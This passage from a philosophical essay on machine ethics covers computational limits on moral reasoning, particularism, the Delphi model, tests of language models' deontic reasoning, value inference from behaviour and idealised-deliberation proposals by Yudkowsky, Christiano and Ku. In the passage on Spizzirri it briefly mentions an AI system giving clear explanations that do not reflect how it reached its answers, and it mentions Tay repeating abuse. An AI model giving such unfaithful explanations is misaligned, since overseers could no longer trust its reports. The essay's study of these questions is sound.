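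Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which is right if a perfect machine must find the exact best answer to every such problem in a reasonable time. But small problems can still be solved exactly, since a carer with four possible actions has only 64 plans to compare, and many hard problems have approximate solutions that are easy to find. However, anyone who settles for an approximation has to say how far from the best is acceptable, as Stenseke observes, and complexity theory can't supply that threshold.

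### How many beings to consider, and how far ahead

If an agent can't calculate everything, it has to choose what to leave out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe this as a choice between breadth and depth. Breadth, *b*, is the number of beings or groups that the agent distinguishes, plus the number of interactions between them that it takes into account. Depth, *H*, is the number of steps ahead for which it works out the consequences. They assume that the total cost is

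α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ,

where α and β are positive constants and *p* is at least 1. The first term is the cost of representing the situation, and the second is the cost of following it into the future.

Let α, β and *p* all be 1, and suppose the agent can do at most 1,000 units of computation. Four people who all interact with one another form six pairs, so the breadth is 4 + 6 = 10, and the agent can look 99 steps ahead. With 13 people, the breadth is 91 and it can look only 9 steps ahead. With 31 people, it can look one step ahead.

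The exact numbers depend on the assumed formula, but there will be some trade-off whenever breadth and depth both use the same fixed resources. The formula also leaves out the work of comparing different plans, which Kanwal and colleagues deliberately set aside. As the carer's example shows, that work can grow exponentially, so looking ahead may take much more than the formula implies.

They illustrate the trade-off with a moderator on a social network of five users. Two are extremists, two are moderates, and the fifth connects the two pairs. Sanctioning a user makes that user less extreme at once but causes resentment, which spreads through the network and fades slowly. The moderator wants to reduce extremism and disagreement, and scores closer to zero are better:

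| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the connecting user too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead will sanction the connecting user as well as the extremists, because this quickly stops extremism from spreading to the moderates. One who looks ten steps ahead will leave that user alone, because resentment in someone with so many connections eventually does more harm. Too little breadth can lead to the same mistake. If the moderator puts the extremists and the connecting user in one group and has to treat everyone in a group alike, the moderator can't sanction only the extremists, however far ahead they look.

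Kanwal and colleagues chose the figures in this example, so it shows that such reversals can happen, but not how common they are. They suggest that people with the same values may disagree because they divide their limited effort differently between breadth and depth. This is plausible for many disagreements about policy. If one person has thought about the next month and another about the next ten years, more calculation might lead them to agree.

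### Limits on applying a standard

It wouldn't make the two programs for Ann and Ben give the same answer. Both finish almost instantly and have nothing left to predict, and their answers differ only because they apply different standards.

Nearly all the results about undecidability and complexity take the standard as fixed, and the difficulty lies in establishing facts, predicting consequences or searching through plans. The robot guard's standard is to hold the engineer if and only if her software can endanger the workers. Stenseke's oracle supplies a value for every plan, and Kanwal and colleagues take a measure of welfare as given. None of these results is evidence that no standard is correct. The proof about the guard even depends on each case having a right choice, since otherwise an algorithm could not choose wrongly.

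Rice's theorem generalizes this point. If a standard depends only on the output a program gives for each input, and some programs meet it while others don't, then no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it meets the standard. Undecidability is separate from disagreement about meaning. The theorem applies to the standard "never outputs the number 7", whose meaning nobody disputes, and two people may mean different things by "fair" even though a program could easily apply either meaning. These examples count against the sceptical conclusion, which Stenseke considers, that no moral language can be decidable while people disagree about what moral words mean.

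The principle that "ought" implies "can" doesn't show that a standard nobody can apply is incorrect. The guard can release the engineer by opening the door, though it may have no way of finding out whether it should. The objection therefore needs a stronger principle, for example that nobody ought to do something unless they can work out that they ought to do it. That principle is a bridge premise, and no theorem about algorithms can establish it.

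Many consequentialists would reject this premise. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick proposed their principle as a standard for judging actions and did not insist that people calculate with it every time they act. On this view, the carer ought to follow whichever plan is in fact best for the patient. Since she can't compare every plan, she may do better keeping to a simple routine, such as giving the pill before the meal.

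## Moral judgement that resists rules, and programs that learn it from examples

The procedures discussed so far apply a written standard. Some philosophers think nobody can write down the standard a good person uses, because it doesn't consist of rules. If so, a program that applies written moral rules will eventually go wrong, however fast the computer is. But many programs now learn from examples and contain no written moral rules.

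### McDowell on kindness and codes

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, uses kindness as his example. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings but doesn't always spare them. Sometimes the important fact is that somebody has a right to something, even though respecting it will upset someone else. A kind person has to notice this, so nobody can be fully kind without also being fair. McDowell concludes that the virtues are one complex ability to recognise what a situation requires, which he compares to perception.

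He then asks whether we could state what a virtuous person knows as a set of principles. If we could, each verdict would follow from a principle and a fact about the situation, and a program could derive it. McDowell thinks that no reasonably adult moral outlook fits into such a code. We can set out his argument, and the extension of it to computers, in five steps:

1. If a set of rules captures a person's moral outlook, then that person will accept the result of applying the rules mechanically in every case.
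2. However carefully someone draws up the rules, cases will turn up in which the mechanical result strikes that person as wrong, even though they haven't changed their mind.
3. Therefore, no set of rules captures a person's moral outlook.
4. An algorithm is a set of rules that a machine applies mechanically.
5. Therefore, no algorithm captures a person's moral outlook.

The first three steps are McDowell's, and the last two apply his conclusion to algorithms. The second step is plausible because exceptions to moral rules have exceptions of their own. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) describe someone who learns that an act breaks a promise and judges it wrong. The person judges it right after learning that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, then wrong again after learning that many more people died as a result. We could write each of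 these exceptions into a code, but McDowell expects we would never finish.

### Features that count both ways

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, which comes in several versions. One holds that there are no true moral principles, and another that a feature can count in favour of an act in one setting and against it in another. Peter Levine's blog post *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* paraphrases Dancy on a case of adultery, in which philosophers may find promise-breaking, deceit, pleasure and love. They may disagree about the verdict, but they usually assume that they know which way each feature counts, an assumption Dancy rejects.

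In the case of Ann and Ben, option A gives Ann a benefit of 10. If this benefit is the pleasure of hearing a funny story, it is a reason to choose A. But if Ann's pleasure comes from watching someone torment a dog, many people would say that it makes A even worse. The adding program gives A the same score in both cases.

A defender of principles can answer that the relevant feature is innocent pleasure, which always counts in favour of an act. But "innocent" is a moral word, so the program would need another rule to identify innocent pleasures. Particularists expect any such rule written only in non-moral terms to have exceptions too.

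That doesn't follow merely from the fact that pleasure can count for or against an action. A computer can follow the instruction "Add pleasure to the score, unless it is pleasure in suffering, in which case subtract it." A program can also handle McDowell's idea that some considerations silence others. He thinks that when courage requires a virtuous person to stay, the danger gives them no reason at all to leave, rather than a reason that is outweighed. A program can represent this if it sets a consideration's weight to zero under certain conditions, though not if it always adds up considerations with fixed weights. To rule out a code, particularists therefore need the stronger claim that the list of conditions never ends, or is too long for anyone to complete.

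### From no principles to no algorithm

Levine draws the conclusion about computers in another post, *consequences of particularism*. He writes that there can be no computational method for moral questions, because such a method would presume that only one consistent good, such as happiness, counts. This is mistaken about computation, since a program can take a thousand considerations into account, and each can count differently from case to case. Levine also doubts that we can find sharp definitions of moral concepts and apply them to cases. That is a better reason to doubt a computational method, but programs recognise handwritten letters without anyone having defined the shape of an "a".

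The five-step argument is flawed because "rules" changes meaning between the third step and the fourth. The second step is plausible for rules such as "keep your promises unless a life is at stake", which a person can write down, understand and apply to a new case. But an algorithm's rules also include instructions such as "multiply this number by 0.37 and add the result to that one", and a program that recognises handwriting may consist of millions of them. We can infer little about codes of this kind from our experience with codes that people can read.

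McDowell supports his view with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, which he uses to attack the idea that acting consistently always means being guided by a principle we can formulate. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes the correct numbers up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The earlier answers are compatible with this continuation, so no finite run of correct answers proves that a mental mechanism will keep producing them. But the argument applies to adding 2 as well as to kindness, and adding 2 is very easy to compute, so the argument can't show that kindness is impossible to compute.

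It's still possible that every program would eventually return a verdict that a good person would reject. The failure of short moral codes is only weak evidence for this.

### Whether learning a concept requires a pattern

Jackson and colleagues argue that particularism makes moral concepts impossible to learn. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their argument in order to resist it. Jackson and colleagues take particularists to believe that wrong acts have nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms. Yet people learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and go on to apply it to new cases, so they must have picked up on something that wrong acts share.

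The things a word applies to may share something complicated. Suppose there are only four games. The first and second share feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. No single feature is common to all four, but each has at least one of F1, F2 and F3. Someone who learns the word "game" might have picked up this pattern, and the pattern for "wrong" might be similar but far longer.

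Tsu replies with a challenge from Garfield. Human minds are limited, so a pattern people can learn should be short and clear. But then it is puzzling that nobody has stated a convincing one, even for "game". If the pattern is too complex to state, Jackson and colleagues need to explain how anyone learns it.

Machine learning offers at least the outline of an explanation. A neural network contains many adjustable values, which training changes gradually in response to examples. It can then classify new cases correctly, although its builders can't put the pattern into words. People may not learn "wrong" this way, but evidently a pattern doesn't have to be short to be learned. I think this weakens Garfield's challenge considerably.

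The missing pattern may also not be unique to ethics. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that evaluative words fail to match descriptions in non-evaluative terms because of general factors that aren't specific to evaluation. If so, "wrong" needn't be harder for a program to learn than "game". But a program that learned to use "wrong" as people do would also learn their mistakes.

### Delphi

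In 2021 Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a language model that returns moral judgements on situations described in everyday English. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Delphi works and criticises the project. Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines five existing datasets and pairs short descriptions of situations with people's judgements. Many of the descriptions come from Reddit, especially a forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied the judgements. These workers were overwhelmingly white and American in the datasets that include information about them.

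For each situation, a network of this kind assigns a probability to each possible judgement. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the judgement that a worker wrote. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the worker's judgement. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 if *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 if *p* is 0.9. Talat and colleagues presume that Delphi's developers used this penalty or something like it.

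Suppose that 70% of workers call an act wrong and 30% call it fine. If the network gives "wrong" a probability of *q*, the average penalty is

−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* is 0.7. The network with the best score is therefore the one that reproduces the division of opinion, even if the 30% are right.

Delphi's developers published these answers, among others:

| Situation | Delphi's answer |
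|---|---|
| Killing a bear, with no reason given | Wrong |
| Killing a bear because it would please one's child | Bad |
| Killing a bear to save one's child | Okay |
| Setting off a nuclear bomb to save one's child | Wrong |

Saving a child changes Delphi's verdict in the bear case but not in the bomb case, and nobody wrote a principle making that distinction. The table therefore illustrates how a program can respond to context without a moral code. Because the developers selected the examples, we can't tell from them how often Delphi got such cases right.

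Other answers were less impressive. Delphi responded "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is sensible health advice but hardly a moral judgement. It also responded "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee while pregnant and to drinking coffee as a Mormon. Talat and colleagues object that the data mix medical advice, religious rules and political opinions with morality. Short descriptions also leave out much of the context that matters, and may be ambiguous. Delphi ranked "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than "stabbing someone over a cheeseburger", but the first phrase could mean either that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim has a cheeseburger.

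### Predicting judgements and judging

Talat and colleagues' main objection is that, even with a perfect dataset, such a program would at best reproduce the judgements of the people who supplied the data, at the time they supplied them. Ethics develops through debate, in which people dissent from accepted norms and sometimes change them, so an average of existing opinions is no substitute for it.

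I think this is right about what the training rewards. I'm less sure that it separates programs from people, who also learn morality from those around them. The difference is that a person can accept an argument against what most people think, while the penalty above has no term for the quality of an argument. A program trained differently might do better.

Talat and colleagues also reject the developers' description of Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about morality. They argue that producing moral judgements is normative, whatever the developers intended. Whether the program produces moral judgements depends on what it prints. "About 70% of these workers would call this wrong" is a report about workers, like the survey forecast about Ann and Ben, whereas "It's wrong" is a moral judgement. The developers could have avoided this confusion by printing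 the percentage.

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that a program that learns all its norms from data will have correct ones only if the data happen, by luck, to be good. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was soon repeating their abuse. Olson proposes a test in which researchers train a program on ordinary judgements, then train it again on the same judgements reversed, so that "you should not hit others with a bat" becomes "you should hit others with a bat". After the second round, the program should have changed its answers about conventions, such as what to wear to a funeral, but not its answers about hitting people.

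To pass the test, a program would need some moral principles that training can't overwrite. Olson acknowledges the objection that those principles would merely reflect the authority of whoever wrote them. The test is open to the same objection, because the researchers must decide beforehand which norms are moral and which are conventions.

### Tests of language models in 2025

General-purpose language models now also give moral advice, and researchers have begun to test how well they reason about obligations. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4. In one task of 640 problems, the models had to judge whether one statement about what is obligatory or permitted follows from another. GPT-4o did best, with 84% correct when the prompt contained only instructions and 97% when it also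 included a solved example of each type of inference.

The content of the sentences affected the results, although it did not affect which inferences were valid. Without solved examples, GPT-4o was right on 94% of problems whose sentences agreed with common sense, 87% of those with made-up words, and 72% of those whose sentences contradicted common sense, such as "it is not obligatory to care for your children". People make similar errors when they judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion.

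Some of the "errors" are debatable, however. Most of the models did badly on inferences from obligation to permission. For example, GPT-4o answered that "you can choose to take care of your health" does not follow from "you must take care of your health". The answer key marks this as wrong, but in ordinary English "you can choose to" suggests that you may also choose not to, so GPT-4o's answer seems reasonable. The key also rejects the inference from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie", which has the same form as the disputed inference about Alf Ross's letter. The models tended to accept it and lost marks, although it is valid in standard deontic logic.

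Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, studied the effect of words such as "must", "should" and "ought to". They added these words to sentences about people's duties and to everyday sentences that express no real obligation. People and GPT-4o then rated how strongly each sentence expressed an obligation, from 0 to 5:

| Sentences | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| About duties, with "must" or a similar word | 4.17 | 4.95 |
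| About duties, without it | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| Everyday, with "must" or a similar word | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| Everyday, without it | 1.90 | 0.10 |

The words influenced people too, but GPT-4o's ratings depended on them almost entirely. It gave low ratings to sentences that described duties without using such a word, although people often recognise a duty in them. One example is a sentence about a father who updates his two children's emergency contact details at school.

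In another experiment, six models classified sentences as "deontic" or not. Adding a word of obligation such as "must" to everyday sentences raised the share that GPT-4o classified as deontic from 2% to 98%, and the share for Llama 3.1 8B from 0% to 54%. But "deontic" can simply mean that a sentence uses the language of obligation, and by that definition GPT-4o was right. When GPT-4o was instead asked whether a sentence mandates compliance in all cases, it classified almost none of the everyday sentences that way, with or without "must".

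Park and colleagues also wrote 110 scenarios in which someone can't fulfil an obligation, and the words made little difference in those. Showing the models four labelled examples and asking them to reason reduced the average share of everyday sentences they counted as obligations from 88% to 28%.

All of these models were old by late 2026, so the scores don't show what current systems can do. The tests' design is a more lasting problem. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the judgements of crowdworkers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so there is often no single answer to use as the standard. They would rather test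 whether a model's verdicts are consistent and fall within a reasonable range, and whether it can justify them.

Some results on justification are encouraging. In several studies, people rated the moral reasoning of language models as highly as that of humans, or higher. But none of the 69 papers investigated whether the reasons a model gave were the basis of its verdict.

Nearly all the papers also used short descriptions whose writers had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only one made models find those facts in a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model can recognize when it needs more information. McDowell thought virtue was mainly the ability to notice what matters in a situation. A model could do well on almost all of these tests without that ability.

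### Inferring values from behaviour

Instead of asking people for moral judgements, a program can try to work out their values from what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and looks for a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that would make the behaviour a good way of getting a high score. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone can't determine the answer. Suppose that Nigel keeps his promise. At least two explanations fit:

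- Nigel values keeping promises, and he chooses whatever best serves his values.
- Nigel values breaking promises, and he chooses whatever worst serves his values.

This works for any behaviour. Let *R* be a reward function, and let *p* be a planner, meaning a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. Define a second planner, *p*′, that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what *p* would do. If we give *p*′ the reward function −*R*, the two minus signs cancel, and it does what *p* does with *R*. The two explanations therefore agree about everything Nigel does in every situation, including what he says about his values, so more observation can't distinguish them. A third kind of planner ignores rewards and always produces Nigel's actual behaviour, so it is compatible with any values.

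Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, but that doesn't help much here. A program for *p*′ needs only one more instruction than a program for *p*, and the planner that ignores rewards may be simpler than either. Yet the choice matters to anyone who wants to help Nigel, because we should remind him of his promise if the first explanation is right and help him forget it if the second is.

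One solution is to assume that people mostly try to get what they value, and to use data only to work out the details. In *The Specification Trap*, a revision of a 2025 preprint, Spizzirri (2026) argues that this sort of assumption only moves the gap between "is" and "ought". Spizzirri's example is the assumption that a person's values form a utility function, which ranks all outcomes on one scale by giving each a number. Spizzirri considers this a moral commitment that looks like a technical choice. The assumption is also false if the philosopher Isaiah Berlin was right that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

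In the case of Ann and Ben, we needed a number *k* for how much the smaller benefit matters compared with the total. Berlin's view implies that there may be no correct *k*. A program could keep the two values separate and leave the options unranked. But as Spizzirri points out about such methods, the program must still choose one option when it has to act.

Spizzirri's trap has three parts: the gap between "is" and "ought", the conflict between values, and the way AI systems change the world for which people specified the values. For example, a system may learn to be transparent by giving clear explanations. If it later becomes able to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, the original specification doesn't distinguish these from accurate ones. Spizzirri's conclusion applies only to specifications that people fix and stop revising, and Spizzirri allows that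 these often work well enough for tools with narrow tasks and outside supervision.

Spizzirri mistakenly treats uncertainty about why someone picked one answer over another as an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought". The person may be acting on a deep conviction or a whim, or may have misunderstood the question. Which of these explanations is true is a fact about the person, and we could often find it out by asking them, given ordinary assumptions about how people think. The gap that Hume's law describes would remain even if we knew all such facts.

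A defender of learning from behaviour can reply that every inquiry needs assumptions. Even predicting what the next swan will look like means assuming that it will resemble earlier ones. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a method with no assumptions, but it gives us no way to choose which assumptions to make. And unlike rival predictions about a swan, the two explanations of Nigel's behaviour will always lead us to expect the same observations.

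We can still reject the second explanation. We each seem to know from our own case that we usually try to get what we want, and it is reasonable to think that Nigel is like us. A program could use that as a premise if somebody supplied it. It might then correctly infer that Nigel values revenge, but it would need another premise to conclude that he ought to take revenge.

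## Defining ought as the output of an idealised computation

Several philosophers have proposed that what people ought to do depends on how someone would react, or what someone would want, under better conditions. For example, Nigel might stop valuing revenge if he calmed down or learned more about the person he blames. If we can describe these better conditions without moral words, what Nigel ought to do becomes a factual question about a hypothetical person, though perhaps one that nobody can answer.

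In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with approval. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine them all vividly. The observer is consistent, has no stake in the outcome and no special feelings for particular people, but is otherwise a normal human being. The observer's knowledge has to exclude moral facts, because the definition would be circular if the observer first had to know which acts were right.

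These qualities don't settle the case of Ann and Ben. The observer knows how much each option benefits them and won't favour Ann for being Ann. But one normal person might care more about the total benefit and another about whoever gets less, so two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and react differently.

Ideal-advisor theories idealise the person who has to act, not a spectator. In 1986 Peter Railton defined a person's good as what an improved version of that person would want the actual person to want. The improved version has full and vivid knowledge of the person's situation and psychology, and reasons about means and ends without error. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk. He doesn't know he is dehydrated, and the improved Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead. Railton assesses moral rightness from a social point of view that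 counts everyone's interests equally.

In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith asked what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. For Smith, being fully rational means having all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberating correctly, which includes making our desires fit together. He expected all fully rational people to end up wanting the same things done in the same circumstances. If they didn't, he thought, there would be no moral facts of the kind we ordinarily assume.

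### Yudkowsky's fixed function

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares rightness to a remainder in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He imagines that our brains automatically tagged every group of objects with its remainder after division by 5. A group of 17 would then seem to us to have the same quality as a group of 2, even if we had never heard of division. It is true that the group of 17 has remainder 2, and someone who thinks it has remainder 3 is wrong, even though the objects carry no physical label.

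Yudkowsky thinks that people compute rightness in much the same way, though they cannot write the computation down. The computation covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if they heard them, so our present values only approximate what the full computation would return.

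The computation takes only a situation as input and doesn't look up anyone's current values. The earlier rule for Ann and Ben scores each option by its total benefit plus *k* times its smaller benefit, so option B wins when *k* is above 1/4. If "ought" names this rule with *k* fixed at 0.3, and a drug then changes everybody's *k* to 0.2, people will start to say that the chooser ought to take A. But their earlier statement that the chooser ought to take B is still true, because it was about the rule with *k* at 0.3. In Yudkowsky's example, a pill that makes him want to kill people might lead him to kill, but it wouldn't make killing right.

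In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky adds that "right" must refer to something logical because no physical change could make it right to slaughter babies, not even rewriting a stone tablet of morality, if one existed. This is a good reason to think that basic moral truths don't depend on how the world happens to be. But many moral realists accept this without thinking that a function in human brains fixes what "right" means.

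### Which function is it?

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected in *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012) that moral reasoning doesn't resemble logic. Once we've checked a proof in a consistent logic, we can accept the conclusion without worrying that another proof will establish the opposite. Moral arguments offer no such security. Dai suggests that, for all we know, a person thinking about fairness is taking a random walk, and someone who heard the same arguments in a different order or mood might reach entirely different conclusions.

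Suppose a deliberator starts with *k* at 0.2. They add 0.2 to *k* whenever they hear an argument about how badly Ben would do, and halve it whenever they hear an argument about the benefits lost by protecting the worse-off. If they hear the argument about Ben first, *k* rises to 0.4 and then falls to 0.2, so A wins. In the other order, *k* falls to 0.1 and then rises to 0.3, so B wins. Repeating the arguments doesn't settle the matter, because in both cases *k* ends up alternating between 0.2 and 0.4, and the verdict depends on which argument came last.

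An algorithm could easily reproduce this deliberator. But "what they would conclude after hearing all the arguments" doesn't determine a verdict until someone specifies the order of the arguments and when to stop.

In the comments on Dai's essay, Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that our reasons for acting have an exact description, and that any idealised version of them would too. He had not claimed to give an exact description of morality. Dai answered that if this just means an algorithm could describe our moral thinking, the same is true of literary criticism. He asked for the "controlling algorithm" that takes moral arguments and unstated reasons as inputs and eventually produces a set of values.

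Another commenter compared our moral reasoning to that of the Pythagoreans, who reasoned badly about numbers and split into factions even though arithmetic was a sound subject. This is a reply to anyone who infers from our muddled arguments that there is nothing to get right. But Dai made the weaker claim that we don't yet know how to reason carefully about morality, and that it may turn out to be impossible. He also pointed out that people looking for the correct theory of rational decisions can expect it to be fairly simple, whereas human values may be complex, which gives the search much less guidance.

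### The charge of relativism

In *By Which It May Be Judged*, three people find a pie. Yancy thinks they should each get a third. Zaire wants all of it, and Xannon thinks a fair division would take everyone's ideas of fairness into account. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. He argues that if "fair" meant only "what people think is fair", people's thoughts about fairness wouldn't be about anything.

Zaire may complain that Yudkowsky has simply chosen a definition that suits him. Yudkowsky replies that when mathematicians assume that two different numbers can't have the same successor, they are indicating what they are talking about, not giving orders. Zaire may have applied the shared idea of fairness incorrectly, or he may have the facts wrong, for example by thinking there are two pies. Otherwise he means something else by "fair" and wants something different.

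The charge of relativism is that this definition makes our values no better than anyone else's. Yudkowsky imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and asks whether it is arbitrary to follow our function rather than the machine's. He answers that our own function also fixes the meaning of "arbitrary" and "justified", and that according to that function nothing justifies turning the world into paperclips. The machine calculates something other than justification, for which he invents the word "clippyflurph".

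This refutes the crude relativism in which believing an act is right makes it right. It does not show that the machine has made a mistake, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it has, since he thinks no argument could persuade every possible mind.

The view is harder to accept when both parties are human. Suppose that after unlimited reflection Ann would settle on a *k* of 0.2 and Ben on 0.3. If Ann says the chooser ought to take A and Ben says the chooser ought to take B, the view implies that both statements are true and don't contradict each other. But Ann and Ben seem to disagree. Will Sawin objects in *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* that treating such people as using different definitions hides their disagreement about what is important.

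### Christiano's hypothetical deliberation

AI researchers have tried to specify such a computation precisely enough for a machine to use. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended theories based on idealised preferences, because human values are too complex to write out directly. This approach is usually called indirect normativity, and it specifies an AI system's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*).

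Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered what he believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restrictions. The definition has roughly these steps:

1. Take data from scans of one person's brain, and define H as a mathematical model of the person that explains the data.
2. Define T as an ideal computer with unlimited time and memory.
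3. Consider what would happen if H could use T for as long as necessary. H might design a pleasant place to live, create a community of other simulated people to help, and work out what should be done.
4. Define U as the number that this process finally returns.
5. Give the AI system the goal of making U as high as possible.

A machine could influence a number that has a purely mathematical definition, because the hypothetical people can use T to simulate worlds like ours, including the machine, and then return a high number if it behaves well. If the machine's reasoning takes this into account, it has a reason to behave well.

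*Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a discussion of the proposal in which Christiano took part, explains that nobody has to run the process, because the machine only has to reason about the likely value of U. For example, it might infer that torturing people would probably lower U. One critic replied with a variant in which the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which it is practically impossible to recover the original. T has unlimited power, so it could recover the data by trying every possibility. We would still expect U to count against torture, because we know the data describe a human being. But the machine couldn't work that out from the definition, so we can't assume it can draw every conclusion we can. Christiano suggested that it could ask people, or borrow their understanding of one another. The critic doubted that this would work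 while we can't formally define "torture" ourselves.

The halting problem also affects this definition. If H accidentally starts a program on T that never stops, the process returns nothing and U has no value. Limiting each program to a million years would prevent this, but Christiano wanted H to be able to run programs of any length, and no safeguard can block every program that never stops while letting all the others run.

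Christiano didn't consider his formalisation an adequate solution, and said that nobody would want to run an AI system with the values it defined. He thought its precision would make objections easier to state.

### Ku's program

June Ku, who came to the problem from academic philosophy, wrote her theory as a computer program. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* describes how it derives a goal from models of brains, assuming unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it:

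1. For each brain, the program looks for a decision algorithm whose structure matches the brain's causal processes and which describes the person's behaviour compactly. It also applies a principle of charity, which favours interpretations that make the person reasonable.
2. It assigns meanings to the symbols in that algorithm. Sense data refer to their own occurrence, and other concepts get their meaning from logical and causal combinations of these.
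3. It works out the person's "rational values" by considering ways in which the person might go on to develop. More weight goes to those that better satisfy the person's own standards for what to value and how to decide, without distorting their values in unrelated ways.
4. It combines everyone's rational values into one ranking of outcomes.

If Nigel values revenge but also thinks that people shouldn't let anger determine what they value, the program would give more weight to versions of Nigel who have got over their anger.

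Nigel's behaviour alone couldn't rule out that he values breaking promises and always does what serves his values worst. Ku's program also examines the processes in his brain, and the principle of charity counts against that interpretation. But Ku assumes that principle, and it doesn't follow from the brain data.

Christiano and Ku had to make many of the same choices:

| Choice | Christiano | Ku |
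|---|---|---|
| Whose values the process starts from | One person's | Those of every adult brain supplied |
| How to represent a person | A model that explains brain scans | A decision algorithm, interpreted charitably |
| Conditions for reflection | Unlimited time and computing power, in surroundings that H designs | Possible developments of the person, weighted by their own standards |
| How to combine results | H and any helpers decide, and return one number | A fixed rule merges people's rankings |

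Christiano leaves most of the philosophy to the hypothetical deliberators, while Ku puts much more of it into the code. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart*, a questioner preferred Christiano's design because Ku's relies on stronger metaethical assumptions. A more general objection to her approach comes from *Against metasemantics-first moral epistemology* (Hambly and Yeo, 2025), which opposes the idea that a theory of what moral words refer to can justify first-order ethical conclusions.

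Putting a theory into code makes some gaps easier to find. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a critic pointed out that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine whether a machine should prefer the middle outcome to a coin toss between the best and the worst. Ku agreed that people's preferences would have to cover such lotteries as well. The critic also noted that the compromise depends on how we list the outcomes. Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about one pair of outcomes. If we list one of the two twice, under different descriptions, they disagree about two pairs, so their rankings look further apart although their values haven't changed.

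Ku said that the only part of the program she knew to be uncomputable was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. She said an approximation could replace it. The rest might still take an astronomical number of steps. About 42% of the procedures had an automated test. These were mostly the easier procedures, because code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one.

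### Moore's open question

Suppose that one of these computations somehow finished and returned "take option A". Someone could understand this and still ask, "But ought I to take A?" In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore used questions of this kind against every attempt to define "good" in other terms. Moore would say that if "what I ought to do" just meant "what the computation outputs", the question about A would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, but it isn't.

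One reply is that an identity can be true without being obvious, as with water and H2O. Similarly, few people can see at a glance that 1,677 times 365 is 612,105.

Yudkowsky also explains why the question would seem open even if his view were correct. We use our sense of rightness without being able to read the computation behind it. If someone printed out the whole computation, we wouldn't recognise it as our own and would ask whether its output was really right, even though "right" and "the output of that computation" would refer to the same thing.

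This weakens Moore's argument. But we would ask the same question if we were shown a printout of the wrong function, so the explanation gives us no reason to believe that any particular function is correct. Chemists had evidence that water is H2O, but it is unclear what would count as evidence for a function that nobody can write down or run.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons found a difference between "water" and moral words. If people on another planet used the word "water" for a different liquid, we would say they were talking about something else. If they used "ought" to guide their actions, as we do, but their use of it came from a different computation, we would probably say they disagreed with us about what to do. This suggests that "ought" doesn't simply name whichever computation its users have.

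Even if the computation always gave the right answer, it might not be what "ought" means. Sawin considers an AI system that wants to know what Bob means by "water". Perhaps a substance is water, in Bob's language, if and only if Bob would decide that it is water given all the time and intelligence he wants. Even so, this can't be Bob's definition, because to decide whether something was water he would have to ask what he would decide, which would depend on what he would decide about that, and so on forever. In a comment on the essay, Dai makes the same point about pi. Ideal deliberators could probably work out its trillionth digit, but "the trillionth digit of pi" doesn't mean "the digit they would announce".

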